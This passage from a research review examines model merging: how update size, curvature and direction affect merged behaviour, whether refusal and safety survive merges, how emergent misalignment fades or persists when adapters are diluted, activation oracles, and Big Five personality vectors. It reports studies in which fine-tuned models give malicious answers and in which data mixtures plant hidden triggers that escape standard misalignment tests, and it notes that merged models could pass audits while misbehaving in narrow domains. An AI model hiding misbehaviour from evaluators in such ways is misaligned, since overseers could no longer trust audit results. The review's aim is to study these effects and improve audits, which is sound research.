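If one update is four times as long as the other, δ is 0.25 and the cosines are 0.97 and 0.24. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model will behave like the parent with the larger update.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the angles alone. The linear merge, W + ½·a + ½·b, contains exactly half of a, however long b is. To first order, the merged model should show half of each parent's change in behaviour. The straight-line baseline already reflects the size of both updates, because it is calculated from the parents' scores, and each parent contains its update in full.

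In a linear merge, the size of an update can therefore cause a departure from the line only through curvature. The second-order deviation grows with the square of the distance between the parents. If two updates are perpendicular and one is four to five times as long as the other, this square is 8.5 to 13 times what it would be if both had the shorter length. So a large update makes a large deviation more likely, but the formula doesn't determine which parent's behaviour the deviation will favour.

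Yoshida and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than their geometric argument that the size of a parent's update matters. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight classification tasks, then replaced one of the eight models with a version trained at ten times the learning rate. The higher rate made updates five to seven times as long. The merged model's average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic, and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. We would expect the larger loss under TIES if large changes decide the sign elections.

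They then rescaled the updates and briefly trained each rescaled model to copy its original's predictions. Accuracy returned to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES. Because they changed the sizes deliberately and repaired the merge by changing them back, this is good causal evidence, at least for image classifiers. *Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that large, unequal updates bias the average of vision models. Its merges worked best for the two tasks with the smallest and most similar updates, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from balance and how much from small size.

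Yoshida and colleagues found even larger losses from a different cause, low confidence. They retrained all eight models with label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give a little probability to the wrong answers. The individual models were still right about 90% of the time, but their merges scored only 51.0% with task arithmetic and 54.5% with TIES. If a parent gives the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, the merged model can get it wrong because merging shrinks the parent's update. Choosing among four levels of harm may involve narrower margins than refusing does. Choudhary and colleagues' three scores don't measure confidence, so their study can't rule out this explanation.

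### A second merge with equal data

To test the effect of dataset size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number as for the grading model, and repeated the merges.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent, 9,000 examples | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
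| Straight-line baseline | 38.7% | 38.9% | 84.6% |
| Linear and SLERP merges | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES merge | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

The refusal scores partly support the explanation based on size. In the linear merge, the effective coefficient for refusal fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when the refusal update had fewer large changes, so refusal dominated less.

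The grading scores don't support it. If a large refusal update had been displacing the grading skill, shrinking that update should have raised grading accuracy. Instead, the linear merge's accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. One explanation is that halving the grading update destroys most of the skill, whatever the other parent contributes. A researcher could test this without a second parent by scoring W + ½·a. An accuracy near 12% would mean that the refusal model didn't displace the grading skill.

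DARE-TIES changed the most. Choudhary and colleagues describe its result as an inversion, because it had the best grading accuracy of any merge but lost most of the refusals. They count it as evidence for the role of size. However, the merge refused 29.2% of adversarial prompts and accepted 92.4% of harmless ones, close to the base model's 28.7% and 92.9%. On both measures it had returned to the base model's behaviour rather than adopting that of the grading parent, which almost never refuses.

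The rerun made the refusal model's update smaller, but it also weakened refusal. The share of the model's weights that had moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, and refusal fell from 88.0% to 77.0%. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A norm-matched merge of the original parents would at least keep the training data fixed, but they leave that to future work.

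### The heads remained, but the skill didn't

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the merged models. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. Gemma-3-1B has 104 of them, four in each of 26 layers. To switch a head off, they replaced its output with the average of that output over 128 prompts. They then searched for the smallest set of heads that kept a model's performance within 3% of its original level.

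The grading model needed 76 heads and the refusal model needed 63, of which 46 were the same. That left 30 heads that only the grading model needed and 17 that only the refusal model needed. The search then identified the heads that each merge needed:

| Merge | Grading-only heads still needed | Refusal-only heads still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13 of 30 (43%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| SLERP | 20 of 30 (67%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
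| TIES | 13 of 30 (43%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| DARE-TIES | 18 of 30 (60%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |

The linear row fits the idea that refusal overwrote grading, but the SLERP row shows that these counts are uncertain. The linear and SLERP merges are nearly the same model, with test scores that differ by at most half a percentage point, yet the search kept 13 grading-only heads in one and 20 in the other. Choudhary and colleagues ran one search per model and caution that each result is only one valid set of heads. A difference between methods means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated searches on the same model.

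The head counts also predict behaviour poorly. DARE-TIES needed the fewest refusal-only heads but refused the most. When shared heads are included, every merge still needed 49% to 65% of the heads the grading model relied on, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. In the rerun with equal data, the bias towards refusal heads largely disappeared, but grading didn't recover.

Choudhary and colleagues infer that merging corrupted the weights within the surviving heads. That is plausible, but a head can remain necessary for the merge to refuse after it has stopped contributing to grades. Alternatively, the heads might still compute a harm level that the model doesn't report because of its tendency to refuse. Training a simple classifier to read the harm level from the merge's internal activations would help distinguish these possibilities.

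All these results come from one small model, one pair of parents and one coefficient. Without testing a range of coefficients, we can't tell whether the grading skill would return gradually or suddenly as the refusal model's share falls.

### Merges in which safety survives

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early warning about safety in merges. They showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. To prevent this, they generated safety data and used it to choose the merge coefficients. Later papers sometimes overstate the finding. For example, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) say in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* that it applies even when every parent is safe by itself.

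Merging can also restore safety. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, and Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried to repair this by merging the fine-tuned model back with the aligned one. They trained models to answer patients' questions and used a classifier to count how often each complied with harmful instructions. The table gives the results on a set of 330 instructions called HEx-PHI:

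| Model | Aligned parent | Fine-tuned parent | Linear merge | Straight line at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

Farn and colleagues chose the coefficient by performance on the medical task. The best values were around 0.5 to 0.6, so the last column is approximate. Gemma's merge was close to the line, and the Llama-3.1 merge was safer than either parent. In the Llama-3 merge, the aligned parent dominated, but the merge kept all the improvement on medical answers.

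Update size can't explain the Llama-3 result. The aligned model is also the base model, so its task vector is zero and merging only shrinks the medical update. The S-shaped relation between log-odds and percentages explains much of the result. The midpoint between 1.2% and 38.9% is about 8% on the log-odds scale, compared with 20% on the percentage scale. If fine-tuning had pushed many prompts only slightly past the point where the model complies, halving the update would return most of them to refusal.

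In the same experiment, SLERP and DARE merges complied with 24% and 23% of the harmful instructions, compared with 4% for linear merging. The gap between SLERP and linear merging is suspicious, because the two methods should give nearly the same result here. It is more likely to come from differences in implementation or coefficients than from the curved path SLERP takes between the parents.

### Direction and sensitivity

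Direction predicts the effect on safety better than size does in Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*. Their method merges a fine-tuned model with a second model trained on safe replies, but only in the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. To find those layers, they subtract an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's weights and treat the difference, V, as the direction of safety training. For each layer's update, ΔW, they compute

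ρ = cos(ΔW, C·ΔW), where C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

C projects the update onto the directions that safety training changed. A low ρ means the update points mostly in other directions, and the method merges a layer if its ρ is below a threshold.

For a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on maths problems, this selected 29 of the 64 adapter layers, in which the safe model received a weight of 20%. Unsafe replies to a set of harmful prompts fell from 28.3% to 8.8%, while maths accuracy stayed at about 78%. The safe model itself gave 6.3% unsafe replies, so linear interpolation between the two models would predict 23.9% at a 20% weight, even if every layer were merged. The safe model again had far more influence than its weight would suggest. It had been trained on only 1,000 examples, so an unusually large safety update seems unlikely to be the reason, although the two updates would have to be measured to confirm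 this.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by distance instead of direction. Unsafe replies fell only to 17.4%, and maths accuracy dropped to 42.1%, evidently because large updates had carried much of the maths skill. They tuned their settings on the test prompts, which may overstate the method's performance, but a check on held-out data for this model gave similar results.

TIES behaved differently with Llama-3.1 than in the Gemma merges. It largely undid both parents' training, leaving maths accuracy at 74.2% and unsafe replies at 12.9%, close to the original aligned model's 73.8% and 11.3%. In Choudhary and colleagues' main experiment, however, the TIES merge followed the refusal parent and refused far more often than the base model. The same method can therefore let one parent take over with one pair of parents and bring the model back to its base behaviour with another.

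Roy and colleagues build the protection of safety into the merge itself. Their method, AlignMerge, searches for the change d to an aligned base model that minimises

Σ c_k·‖d − t_k‖² + p·‖P·d‖² + q·max(0, Q_min − Q)²

The first term keeps the merge close to the parents' task vectors, t_k, weighted by c_k. The second penalises movement in directions that affect alignment, which P identifies. The third applies only if an alignment score, Q, falls below a chosen minimum. The constants p and q set the strength of the penalties.

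The first two terms measure distance with the Fisher information, which reflects how much the model's output probabilities change when its weights change. In Roy and colleagues' two-weight example, one unit of movement counts as 9 in the sensitive direction and 1 in the other. A short update in a sensitive direction can therefore matter more than a longer one elsewhere, which is another reason not to predict dominance from length alone.

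Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge produced better alignment than competing methods across five model families. Their main measure, the Alignment Quality Index, is based on how cleanly a model's internal representations of safe and unsafe prompts separate. Because AlignMerge uses this index as Q, a higher score is partly built into the method. They also report lower toxicity and higher alignment ratings from another model, which are more independent evidence. But even complete success would show only that a constrained merge can stay safe, which leaves open whether unconstrained merges behave as mixtures of their parents.

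### Different parents and different measures

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in the parent models. Hammoud and colleagues included a misaligned model, Farn and colleagues repaired side effects of harmless training, and Choudhary and colleagues, like Djuhera and colleagues, added a model trained specifically for safety. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that refusal rates depended much more on the base model and the added parent than on the merging method. They also found that an apparent safety gain from adding maths skills was largely a scoring artefact.

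The choice of measure also matters. Farn and colleagues' Llama-3 merge kept most of the aligned model's refusals, whereas Hu and colleagues found that ToxiGen safety scores fell to around the pretrained model's level as they mixed pretrained weights back into instruction-tuned models. The two results are compatible because the second parent in Hu and colleagues' merges had no safety training, and they measured toxicity instead of compliance with harmful instructions.

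Choudhary and colleagues' merges refused 81% to 85% of adversarial prompts, compared with 28.7% for the base model. If the researchers had tested only these prompts, the merges would have looked successful. They found the drawbacks only because they also tested the other parent's skill and included harmless prompts, 19% to 27% of which the merges refused.

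## What happens to behaviours that arose as side effects of training?

The refusal and grading skills in the merges above were intended results of training. Fine-tuning can also produce unintended behaviour, which a merged model may inherit. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

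### Emergent misalignment and the models built to study it

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

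Models trained on insecure code were awkward to study further. The most misaligned open model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built cleaner examples using three datasets of ordinary questions with harmful answers, covering medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports. Their best models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. The effect appeared in all nine models they tried, which had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. The misalignment also spread well beyond the training subject, since 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers weren't about sport.

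A commenter on the post doubted that this deserves a special name, arguing that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are similar, and that fine-tuning always changes answers most on prompts that resemble the training data. The reply was that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting the murder of a husband is a big step. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "broad", but if the effect does weaken as prompts become less like the training data, that would also affect how the behaviour fades in a merge.

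Wang and colleagues explain the leap from narrow training to broad misalignment through characters that a model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into many separate features, and found one that was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. In their account, training on narrow bad advice makes a model more likely to adopt a bad character, which then behaves badly on other topics too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, where strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. If training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice strengthen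 the same character, a merge of the two resulting models should keep it.

### How Zhou and Rodolà set up their merges

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (September 2026), Luca Zhou and Emanuele Rodolà merged several of these models, using the medical and financial LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't test full-weight merges, which also change parts of the network that an adapter doesn't change, such as the output layer. Such a test is feasible, because Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with full fine-tuning.

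To dilute a misaligned adapter, researchers merged it linearly with a second adapter, the "diluter", whose norm was matched to the first adapter's in each module. The diluter was either random or trained on an unrelated, harmless task, and α is its share of the merge.

Zhou and Rodolà scored each merge on two sets of eight questions. The broad set includes questions such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. The narrow set puts the same questions in the adapter's subject area, so the bored user is now waiting in a bank. The narrow score therefore mixes two kinds of behaviour, because some questions call for advice like that in the training data, while others, such as one on gender roles in finance, test for general misbehaviour in a familiar setting. Zhou and Rodolà had to write the narrow set for the financial models themselves, and they advise readers to treat the medical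 results as the primary evidence.

They measure retention. Because both base models scored zero on misalignment, retention here reduces to the merge's misalignment rate divided by the original adapter's.

A language model judged the answers, using cutoffs of the kind discussed earlier. To check it, Zhou and Rodolà had a person label 62 answers and a second model label 621. They report agreement as Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

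κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person agreed with the judge on 90% of answers (κ = 0.80), and the second model's κ was 0.79. With only 62 answers, the person's κ could plausibly be from about 0.65 to 0.95, but the judge is clearly detecting something that a person also sees. The small number of questions is a greater concern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misalignment varies considerably from question to question, so a different set of eight questions might give different retention figures.

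### A misaligned partner and a benign one

The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after a misaligned adapter was merged with either a second misaligned adapter, trained on the other subject, or a benign one. For the misaligned pairs, 100% means that the merged model's score fell on the straight line between its parents' scores. The last column shows how much misalignment an output mixture with a harmless parent retains.

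| α | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, benign partner | Output mixture with a harmless parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 92% | 78% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 86% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 86% | 51% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 88% | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 83% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
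| 0.6 | 96% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The misaligned pairs kept 83% to 96% of the behaviour, as the persona explanation predicts. All 14 values are below 100%, which may reflect a small real loss. However, each value is based on about 480 answers, and all seven values for a pair depend on the same two parents' scores, so overestimating a parent's rate would lower several of them at once.

Equal merges with a benign partner kept only 1% of the misalignment, far less than an output mixture would have kept.

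Narrow misalignment also fell, but more slowly. For the medical Qwen adapter at α = 0.4, the merge kept 37% of its narrow misalignment and 10% of its broad misalignment. If the benign parent scores zero, the effective coefficients are 0.63 and 0.90, respectively. Across four misaligned adapters and seven coefficients, narrow retention was significantly higher than broad retention in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly lower in none. Adding two more benign partners for the Llama models, a maths adapter and a retrieval adapter, brought the total to 44 of 56, and narrow retention was still never significantly lower.

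The size of the gap varies a good deal. With a random partner at α = 0.25, the medical Qwen adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow misalignment, but the financial one kept 87% and 88%. Norm-matching doesn't seem to create the gap, because it remained at all five coefficients tested when Zhou and Rodolà merged the maths adapter at its original scale. (The retrieval adapter at its original scale was the partner that removed both behaviours at a 10% share.)

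The merging method also affected how much of each behaviour survived. At α = 0.1 on Qwen, linear merging kept 85% of both behaviours, while TIES kept 48% of the broad one and 66% of the narrow one. Small differences between methods are less reliable, because linear merging at α = 0.25 kept 36% of broad misalignment in this comparison but 51% in the main sweep. Sampling noise or different ingredients could explain that gap.

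### Does the gap show that the behaviours are stored differently?

Averaging could explain why a merged model keeps what both parents share and weakens what only one of them has. But Zhou and Rodolà argue that it can't explain why two behaviours carried by the same update fade at different rates, because averaging scales a parent's whole update by one factor. They attribute the difference to how the model encodes each behaviour.

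This reply works against the idea that behaviour itself is linear in the weights. If it were, both kinds of misalignment would have stood at 60% at α = 0.4. But a single scaling factor can easily produce two different rates of decline if behaviour responds to it along an S-curve. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −6 in the base model for both sets of questions. Fine-tuning raises them to +3 on narrow questions and −0.4 on broad ones, which gives misalignment rates of 95% and 40%. A benign partner at α = 0.4 leaves 60% of each increase:

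| Questions | Log-odds before merging | Log-odds after merging | Rate before | Rate after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | +3.0 | −0.6 | 95% | 35% | 37% |
| Broad | −0.4 | −2.64 | 40% | 7% | 17% |

The two behaviours in this example differ only in how strong they were at the start. The commenter's gradient would produce this difference, because training would strengthen a behaviour less on prompts far from the training data, so it would drop below the steep part of the curve there first. The same arithmetic explains the misaligned pairs. If both parents raise the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount, their average does too, so the behaviour doesn't fade.

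Two other experiments make an S-curve plausible, because in both an internal change built up before behaviour changed. Nadaf added the internal activity associated with a reckless speaker to an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B in increasing amounts, and misalignment rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and found that the toxic persona feature strengthened when 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

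Zhou and Rodolà's second line of evidence comes from deleting parts of a single adapter without merging it with another. When they kept only the largest 25% of the entries in the medical Qwen update, 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow misalignment remained. On Llama, 57% of the broad and 80% of the narrow misalignment remained. When they kept a random 25% instead, almost none remained on either model. TIES has a trimming step that keeps the largest 20% of changes. Since most of this behaviour survives similar trimming, the heavy losses under TIES probably come from another part of the method.

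They conclude that changing an update's direction causes the damage, not discarding its small entries. However, their comparison is uneven because the two versions keep the same number of entries but very different amounts of the update. If the entries roughly follow a bell curve, the largest quarter holds about 72% of the update's squared length, and a random quarter holds 25%.

They also found that narrow misalignment survived random deletion better than broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons, 24 of them significant, and inferred that the model stores it more redundantly. But deleting a random half of an update halves it, on average, in every direction, so the result should resemble an equal merge with a harmless partner. A random half of the Qwen update did keep 1% of the broad misalignment, the same as the equal merge. DARE, which deletes random entries but enlarges the rest to compensate,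 kept about as much of both behaviours as linear merging did. Random deletion may therefore be another way of shrinking the update, in which case the S-curve explains its results too.

Nadaf's work is another reason to suspect a common cause. Blocking the reckless-speaker activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also eliminated the narrow bad advice. Nadaf cautions that both scores come from the same alignment ratings, so the two results aren't independent.

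A fairer test of whether the behaviours are stored separately would match their starting strength. Researchers could select broad and narrow questions on which the unmerged adapter misbehaves equally often, then dilute the adapter and compare the rates of misbehaviour. If the rates still differed, that would be much better evidence for Zhou and Rodolà's explanation.

### What a safety audit could miss

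The practical danger doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Suppose an adapter gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions and 80% of medical ones. At the retention rates for the medical Qwen merge at α = 0.4, those rates would fall to 4% and about 30%. The model would seem nearly harmless to an auditor who asked only general questions, and the auditor would miss the misaligned medical answers. The range of α where this happens is limited, since both behaviours had nearly disappeared at α = 0.5.

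Mixing training data can hide misalignment in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed a question so that the bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. Misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code.

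These models were trained on mixed data, and merging weights might not create the same hidden triggers. But Zhou and Rodolà's narrow questions, much like the fishing question, move a general prompt into the setting of the bad training data. Their narrow retention may therefore partly measure this kind of conditional misalignment.

Further training can also reduce broad misalignment while leaving behaviour that tests for it don't measure. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the insecure-code model of Wang and colleagues showed only 0.5% broad misalignment. But by the end of that training, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code was.

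An audit of a merged model should therefore include questions from each parent's training subject, in formats that resemble the training examples. Clean results for the parents aren't enough when their training data is unknown, because a parent may have a hidden trigger. Dubiński and colleagues also found that some questions produced the most misalignment at intermediate data mixtures, although average misalignment rose steadily. A proposed sweep would run such questions at every merge coefficient to see whether merged models show the same pattern.

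### An ability found only after joint training

Zhou and Rodolà's third result concerns a useful side effect of training activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the target model on a prompt, record its activations, add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens and then ask the oracle a question in ordinary language. The training questions are simple, such as whether a text is positive. Even so, the oracles could sometimes, without being trained to do so, identify a secret word that a target model had learned to hint at but never say.

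Zhou and Rodolà merged two oracles based on Qwen3-8B, one trained to classify texts from their activations and the other to answer questions about system prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives. They compared the merges with an oracle trained jointly on both tasks. They counted only prompts on which the base model didn't already reveal the secret word.

| Oracle | Secret words found |
|---|---|
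| Single-task parents | at most 9.5% |
| All merges of the two | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Jointly trained | 23.7% |

The best merge, an equal linear one, recovered 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words but 84% of its classification skill, measured above chance. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging can't create an ability that is weak in both parents. That claim is slightly too strong, since the best merge beat both parents by at least 3 points, though selecting the best of many merges inflates that margin. The best merge still fell far short of joint training.

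The joint oracle may also have benefited from training on more examples, apart from any benefit of combining tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles improve when their training data is more varied and when there is more of it, and adding a second task usually adds examples. Training each single-task parent on as many examples as the joint oracle would show how much of the 23.7% comes from quantity alone.

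### How far the parents' updates can reach

To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà asked how much of the joint oracle's update, J, could be built from the two parents' updates, A and B. They looked for the two numbers x and y that minimise

‖J − x·A − y·B‖²

The best combination, P, is the projection of J onto the plane that contains A, B and every linear merge of the two. The plane captured 37% of J's squared length (‖P‖² / ‖J‖²) for the Qwen oracles and 30% for a similar set based on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate coefficients for every module raised these shares only to 40% and 33%. The parents' updates were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so they had hardly cancelled each other out.

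Zhou and Rodolà then restored the missing part gradually, using

P + γ·(J − P)

At γ = 0, the oracle found 9.7% of the secret words, about as many as an ordinary merge. At γ = 1, where it is the joint oracle again, it found 23.7%. Between these points, accuracy rose, staying within 1.4 percentage points of a straight line. Adding only the missing part to the base model gave 0%. The missing part is therefore needed in combination with the rest of the update, and isn't a separate secret-word skill.

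Zhou and Rodolà list a cosine of −0.43 between the remainder and the classification update for Qwen. This doesn't fit the description above, because the remainder of a least-squares projection must be perpendicular to both parents. The figure presumably refers to some other remainder, such as the joint update minus the plain sum of the parents.

A low captured share also doesn't prove that a behaviour is out of reach, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The best merge recovered most of the classification skill even though the plane holds only 37% of the joint update. Two controls would make the geometric argument stronger:

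- Training the joint oracle again with a different random seed would show how much of one joint update another captures. If that share were also low, the 37% would mean little.
- Shrinking J to the length of P, which is 61% of its own, would show whether P fails because of its direction or only because it is shorter. The misalignment results make this a serious possibility, since shrinking an update to 60% can remove most of a behaviour without changing its direction at all.

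The geometry doesn't support Zhou and Rodolà's reply about linearity either. The sceptic would expect an average to lack any ability that both parents lack. The failed merges are still informative, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, so combining the parents might have produced the ability anyway.

Merges sometimes seem to achieve this. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a finance model and a maths model that both gave wrong answers to a question about a financial table. Their merge read the right values from the table and calculated correctly. This is a single example chosen for illustration. It resembles the earlier case of knowledge and format, in which each parent supplies one step of the answer.

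Tasks that need two skills at once are often harder for merges than this example suggests. In *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models*, Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues (2025) tested combinations such as summarising a conversation and translating the summary in a single step. They report that existing merging methods failed to do this adequately. When they started from the merged adapters and trained a small number of extra parameters on the combined task, the results were comparable to those of an adapter trained for it from scratch. A merge can therefore be close to an ability it doesn't show, but reaching that ability required further training, which plain merging doesn't include.

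For emergent misalignment itself, the comparison between merging and joint training is less clear, because which method looks worse depends on the measure. Nadaf compared the sum of four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different subject, with one adapter trained on all four subjects together. Joint training raised the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers by 128.2, and the sum of adapters raised it by 115.6. But joint training also raised the log-probability of aligned answers more, by 83.9 compared with 62.1. The difference between misaligned and aligned answers therefore shifted towards misalignment by about 9 more in the merged model. These figures come from one model and one researcher.

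## Does a merged model have a consistent personality and consistent values?

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A merged model could inherit each trait in proportion and still lack a consistent personality, for example by describing itself as cautious and then gambling. Its values could also be inconsistent, because preferences that look reasonable one at a time may not form a ranking.

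### Turning one trait up and down

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied task arithmetic to the Big Five personality traits. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once for a high and once for a low level of each trait, using 10,000 example dialogues each time. They added each of the ten resulting task vectors, which they call personality vectors, to the original model at 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0.

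A GPT model scored the results by rating answers from 1 to 5 in an interview based on the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), a standard questionnaire. A vector's strength correlated with the score for its trait at above 0.9. Agreeableness scores, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9.

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 moves from the original model to a fine-tuned one. The correlation is good evidence that traits change steadily over this range, but weak evidence that they follow a straight line. The S-curve in the earlier log-odds example has a correlation of 0.98 with the coefficient, even though it bends well away from a straight line. The high-openness model also already scores 5.0, the top of the rating scale, at full strength, so doubling its vector can't raise the score.

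Personality vectors did less well when other researchers tested them. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, used them as a baseline on Qwen3-14B, with traits from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. The correlation between the trait intensity they requested and the intensity measured in the models' answers was 0.62 overall, with 0.84 for both thinking and feeling but −0.15 for intuition. Chen and Pan were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune personality vectors. Most of the prompting methods they tried also had negative correlations for intuition, which suggests that the low score was partly due to the trait or its questions.

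### Why subtracting a trait doesn't always reverse it

If personality vectors worked like a dial, subtracting a low-extraversion vector would make a model more extraverted. Sun and colleagues write that this happened, but their own scores contradict them:

| Trait | Original model | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
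| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting either the high or the low vector lowered the score for every trait. Subtracting the high one always lowered it more, so the vectors do carry some information about direction. But all ten vectors are also similar, with cosines above 0.3 between them, probably because every fine-tune taught the model to chat in the first person as a character. Subtracting any of them removed some of that ability, and the models began to answer interview questions with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings.

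The shared part matters for mixtures too, because a merge of a trait's high and low parents would keep it. Sun and colleagues didn't merge opposite parents in their main experiments, so this sweep remains a proposal. Agreeableness would suit it best because the straight-line baseline for an equal merge is (4.69 + 1.33) / 2 = 3.01, well below the 4.24 that a merge would score if it had returned to the original model.

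### Merging all five traits

Sun and colleagues also added five vectors at once, one for each trait. They built all 32 combinations of high and low traits at four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4, which gave 128 models. They stopped at 0.4 because the models followed instructions less well when the strengths added up to more than 2.0.

The average correlation between a vector's strength and its trait score fell to 0.58, from more than 0.9 for single vectors. It was lowest for neuroticism (0.42) and highest for conscientiousness (0.69). DARE raised the average to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave 0.83, higher than any merge.

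Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between overlapping vectors. However, the five-trait merges also covered a much narrower range of strengths, which lowers a correlation by itself. If the high and low vectors for one trait form a single scale from −2 to +2, and the scores have a correlation of 0.95 with it, then narrowing the scale to between −0.4 and +0.4 lowers the correlation to about 0.57 without any interference. This calculation assumes that the slope and random scatter stay the same, and it may exaggerate the effect because some of the scatter in the wide sweep comes from scores levelling off at the ends. Recalculating the single-trait correlations for strengths up to 0.4 would show how much of the drop could be due to interference.

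The merges controlled writing style less well than they controlled interview answers. Sun and colleagues asked each model to describe itself in 300 words, then counted the types of words that psychologists associate with each trait. The average correlation between these counts and vector strength was 0.18, or 0.30 with DARE. Word counts from one short text are noisy, and prompting reached only 0.29 on this measure.

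### Adapters trained on both poles

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to raise or lower each Big Five trait in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, a teacher model wrote a preferred reply in the target character and a rejected reply in the opposite one. Each adapter therefore learned mainly what distinguishes the two characters, much as contrastive weight steering isolates the difference between two models fine-tuned toward opposite behaviors.

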